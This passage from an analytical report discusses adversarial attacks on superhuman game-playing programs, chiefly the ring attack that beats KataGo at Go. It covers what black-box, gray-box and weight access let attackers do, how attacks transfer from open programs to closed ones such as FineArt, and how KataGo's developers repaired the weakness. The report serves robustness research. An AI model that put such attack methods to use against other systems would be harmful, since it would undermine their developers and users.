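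DeepNash approximates this process with a neural network and discards very unlikely moves when it plays. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players, which placed it third on the online platform Gravon. It also won over 97 per cent of its games against earlier programs. According to Straka and colleagues, another program using regularised learning had reached superhuman play by 2026.

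Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as robust against opponents who try to exploit it. This claim rests mainly on theory, because estimating a best response during training is infeasible in Stratego. The fifty ordinary ranked games DeepNash played are little evidence of how it would do against a trained adversary.

### Trials in Go

Of these methods, only CFR has a well-documented trial in Go, in *Student of Games*, and nobody appears to have trained an adversary against that program. No Go program of KataGo's strength appears to have used PSRO, a league with exploiters, DeepNash's method or population training.

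The methods that need many opponents are limited by the compute they require. In the nine rounds of iterated training, each adversary took about 570 GPU-days on average. At that rate, a population of a hundred would take 57,000 GPU-days, more than all of KataGo's training up to May 2024.

The methods also address different problems. DeepNash's penalties and the averaging in CFR stop training from cycling through the same strategies, whereas the Go victims in iterated training kept their old defences and lost to new kinds of ring. Exploiters are better suited to that problem because they search for positions that ordinary self-play misses. Iterated training already used one exploiter at a time, so to improve on it, a league would have to find many more kinds of ring with the same compute, or find them early enough for the main program to learn what they have in common.

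## What open models let researchers do

OpenAI let the public play against its Dota 2 program for four days, and nearly all that outsiders know about its weaknesses comes from those games. KataGo's developers publish the program, its networks and the games it trained on. This openness is a large part of why most of the evidence on trained adversaries comes from Go.

### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, outsiders can only play against a program, which reveals its moves but not the probabilities or evaluations behind them. This was enough for Kellin Pelrine to beat a KataGo bot on KGS that had no connection with the research team. It is also the only access outsiders have to FineArt, a closed Chinese program. In an interview with Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse said that professionals can challenge FineArt on the Fox server, where it gives them two stones and still wins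 about nine games in ten.

In principle, an attacker can train an adversary just by playing against the victim, without access to its weights. Wang and colleagues describe a version of their search in which a separate network learns to predict the victim's moves. That network can start as a copy of the victim's, which requires the weights, or from random weights, which requires only games, but a great many of them. *Imitating Opponent to Win*, the earlier study of two-player games, used tens of millions of time steps to imitate its victims, and Wang and colleagues expected Go to require more. They report no results for either starting point.

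Gray-box access, the ability to run the victim's network on any position, made the main attacks practical. The adversary's search uses that network to predict the victim's replies in positions that never appear on the board. The original cyclic adversary trained on about a million games. With a hundred turns per game and 600 search steps per turn, half of them using the victim's network, it would have made about 30 billion queries. An attacker with a copy of the network can run these queries as fast as the hardware allows, whereas a company that offers its program only through a website could limit queries or charge for them. The tests on altered positions and endgame problems need the same kind of access but far fewer queries.

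With the weights, researchers can also look inside the network. To find out how training on rings had changed KataGo, Wang and colleagues compared the 2022 network with four earlier and four later ones, spaced about equally in training. Only the last two had trained on ring positions. When the researchers gave all nine networks a ring position as input, those two differed from the 2022 network much more than the others did, so longer training alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Researchers can also use the weights to train a network further, as in the iterated defence, where all nine victims descend from the 2022 network.

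Researchers can also use an open model's code and training history. KataGo's code contained a function that finds pass-alive territory, and the researchers used it to write their rule against early passing. They built the curriculum for the ring attack from KataGo's saved checkpoints. The first three were six-block networks, the same size as the adversary's, so they were weak opponents and took little computation to run.

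Researchers can also use checkpoints to measure how specific an attack is. By the end of its training, the passing adversary beat the 2022 network almost every time but won only about 22 per cent of games against an older checkpoint that it had earlier beaten easily. Someone with a single version of KataGo could not have discovered this. Later checkpoints let researchers follow the repair. KataGo trains networks of several designs on the same games, and Wang and colleagues tested the original cyclic adversary against three of these designs. Its win rate fell at about the same pace against all three, relative to the amount of data each had trained on. This suggests that the improvement came from the new games rather than a change of design.

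### A private victim and a public one

DeepMind's researchers had complete access to the AlphaZero agents they attacked, but nobody else had any, so Wang and colleagues had to ask them how strong the main victim was. The DeepMind team replied that they had used AlphaZero's original code, trained the agent for the full 800,000 steps and checked the copy with two of AlphaZero's creators. Their reply settled whether the copy was faithful, but not how well it would play against KataGo or a person. Estimates of its strength therefore relied on published comparisons with other programs, which is why they disagreed so widely.

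For KataGo, the same researchers could play the games they needed. One step in their rating estimate required the Elo gap between the 2022 network without search and an older network with 1,600 visits. They played 3,200 games between the two, of which the 2022 network won 27, and calculated a gap of about 823 points. Anyone can repeat the match to check this figure.

Because the AlphaZero agents are private, outsiders also cannot find out whether they misjudge rings, or whether DeepMind's adversary would lose to amateurs.

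The researchers could use ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero because their developers had released the finished networks. They used ELF's record against professionals to link program ratings to human ratings. Both programs also served as independent victims, and Wu had already tested them on ring-shaped groups a couple of years before the attack. Leela Zero's network still worked for the transfer tests, although the project had already released its final version. Without these programs, the researchers would have had much less evidence that the weakness extended beyond KataGo.

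The lack of released weights also limits what researchers know about transformers. Tseng and colleagues point out that Ju and colleagues released no weights for their mixed network, ResTNet, with an earlier version of their study, so others could not train a new adversary against the network.

### How KataGo is produced

KataGo's first three major training runs took place on private machines or with the help of sponsors, including Jane Street. The project has published every network and all the training data from these runs. On 28 November 2020 it opened a public run, which continues from the third run's best network.

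Volunteers install a program that plays KataGo against itself on their own graphics cards and uploads the games. The project trains new networks on these games and sends them back to the volunteers' machines for the next round. Some volunteers also run rating games between networks. Anyone can look up the games on the project's site, where KataGo reported these totals in April 2026 and KataGo the later ones:

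| | April 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 1,385 | 1,520 |
| Training games | 93.4 million | 106.3 million |
| Networks | 941 | 958 |

By autumn 2026, ten people or groups had generated just over half of all the training games in the public run. In one week in April, only 51 contributors were active, and one of them produced 60 per cent of the games. The run could slow considerably if a few of its largest contributors left.

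Outside developers also train their own networks. In March 2026 a contributor known as hzy, with support from the company ZhiziGo, released a network trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a different optimiser. In April it was the strongest network with a reliable rating on the site. hzy and ZhiziGo released a larger network that month, and the main run began using it to generate games from which later official networks learn.

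KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists more specialised networks, some of which would be interesting to attack. One has only six blocks, too few to process the whole board at once, so it may be unusually weak when large groups race to capture each other. Another seems to have been optimised for beating superhuman programs and may play badly when it is behind or in unfamiliar positions. Others specialise in small boards, boards larger than 19 by 19, or a single famous problem from the 1700s. No published study appears to have trained an adversary against any of them.

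### Replication and repair

Wang and colleagues put their attack code online with instructions for running it, and many of the games are on FAR AI's website. The public could also play against the adversary during its month on KGS. Other people could therefore check most of the main claims: that KataGo misjudges rings, that the adversary exploits this, that novices can beat the adversary, and that a person can carry out the attack.

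The studies that trained adversaries against KataGo share several researchers, and no separate group appears to have published its own adversary. There is still little doubt that the weakness exists, because anyone can set up a ring and look at KataGo's evaluation. It is less certain how much computation a different team would need to find such a weakness.

The repair was quick because Wu, who was in charge of KataGo's training, could use the attackers' results directly. The researchers gave Wu game records, and on 15 December 2022 Wu announced on Discord that the training now included ring positions. The first version of the paper to include the ring attack apparently dates from 8 January 2023, after the repair had begun. Adversaries then beat Wu's new networks too, which supplied more positions for training.

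KataGo had been public for more than three years before a team found a way to exploit the weakness, using a training method and a large amount of computing power. Public access made the team's search possible and later helped others correct the error.

Morse told Lantz that KataGo's openness was probably one reason the organisers chose it for the match against Shin Jin-seo. Spectators ran their own copies during the games, and some copies using much more search rated different moves higher. KataGo's first move of the opening game puzzled Morse, who thought it extremely unlikely under the match settings and more typical of a special mode for handicap games. Someone running a copy at home can spot such an unusual move, but cannot explain it without the exact settings and random choices of the machine in Seoul.

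### What openness costs

Keeping a program closed does little to protect it if it shares a weakness with an open one. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop a method on an open system and use it against a closed one. This has already happened in Go, where people have used the ring attack to beat FineArt without needing its weights or its network's outputs.

FineArt would still have had its weakness if KataGo had been private, because the weakness probably comes from a design the two programs share. Attackers learned from publication where to look, but FineArt's developers got the same information, along with positions they could train on. There appears to be no public record of whether they did.

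Released weights also can't be recalled. A company that runs its program on its own servers can replace a faulty network for every user at once, but people who downloaded KataGo's 2022 network can keep using it indefinitely. Modified copies cause a similar problem. In 2024, competitive players privately fine-tuned a network called FD3, which later became public. The KataGo project considers it about as strong as the official networks of April 2025, or slightly stronger, but warns that it may not receive the latest corrections for blind spots. Someone who chooses a network by its rating could end up with a less robust one.

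Publishing a defence also makes it easier to attack. The adversaries that beat KataGo's later networks were trained against exact copies of them for hundreds of GPU-days, with no one to notice or interrupt. Updating the victim during an attack, as Tseng and colleagues suggest, cannot work if the attacker has a copy.

A more ordinary downside is cheating, which Morse calls "really prevalent online". Any strong program that people can run at home makes cheating easier, whether or not its code is public.

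For Go, the benefits of open models seem clearly greater than the risks. A successful attack makes someone lose a game, and the developer could start fixing the program within weeks. The balance could be different for a system whose failures injure people, particularly if its users are slow to install fixes. Even then, keeping the model secret would help only if attackers had no similar system to practise on.

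### What remains out of reach

KataGo is free to use, but training an adversary against it takes a lot of computation. The original cyclic adversary would have taken about six years to train on a single V100 GPU. The researchers used four types of newer GPU, for a total of 933 GPU-days. A small laboratory can test KataGo on fixed positions, and a strong player can try the ring attack by hand, but few groups can afford to train a new adversary for each major release.

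As a result, people disagree about the current networks even though anyone can download them. Morse told Lantz that the familiar ring attack no longer works on KataGo, which conflicts with Ke Jie's remarks of the same month. Neither Morse nor Ke Jie gave test results. Morse also expects many other weaknesses, including some that people would find hard to understand, but sees little point in looking for them because KataGo can train on whatever turns up. The evidence so far supports the expectation of other weaknesses better than the argument against looking for them, since training on known rings repeatedly left other kinds of ring that still worked.

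Much of what is known about KataGo is also scattered through informal channels. Players report its mistakes on a Discord server. Wang and colleagues relied on a Discord message from Wu to learn how deeply the volunteers' copies searched during self-play, which affects every estimate of the training compute. Tseng and colleagues cite Discord messages for the number of ring positions used in training. The leading explanation of the weakness appeared in a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. In September 2026 the project's site mentioned investigations into training problems with the new transformers but referred readers to Discord for the findings. All of this is public in a sense, but it is hard to search and could disappear if a server closed.

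Outsiders cannot confirm what type of network FineArt and Golaxy use. They can try to capture a ring of stones in a game against either program, but if the attempt failed, they could not tell whether the developers had repaired the weakness, the program had searched more deeply, or they had played badly themselves.

Outside testing of the leading language models falls between these extremes, because the developers negotiate access with chosen organisations. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff members of the nonprofit METR had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and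 Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Such evaluators may learn about internal company practices that a downloaded model would not reveal. But a researcher who doubts their findings cannot obtain the same model to repeat the test, whereas anyone with enough computing power can do so with KataGo.
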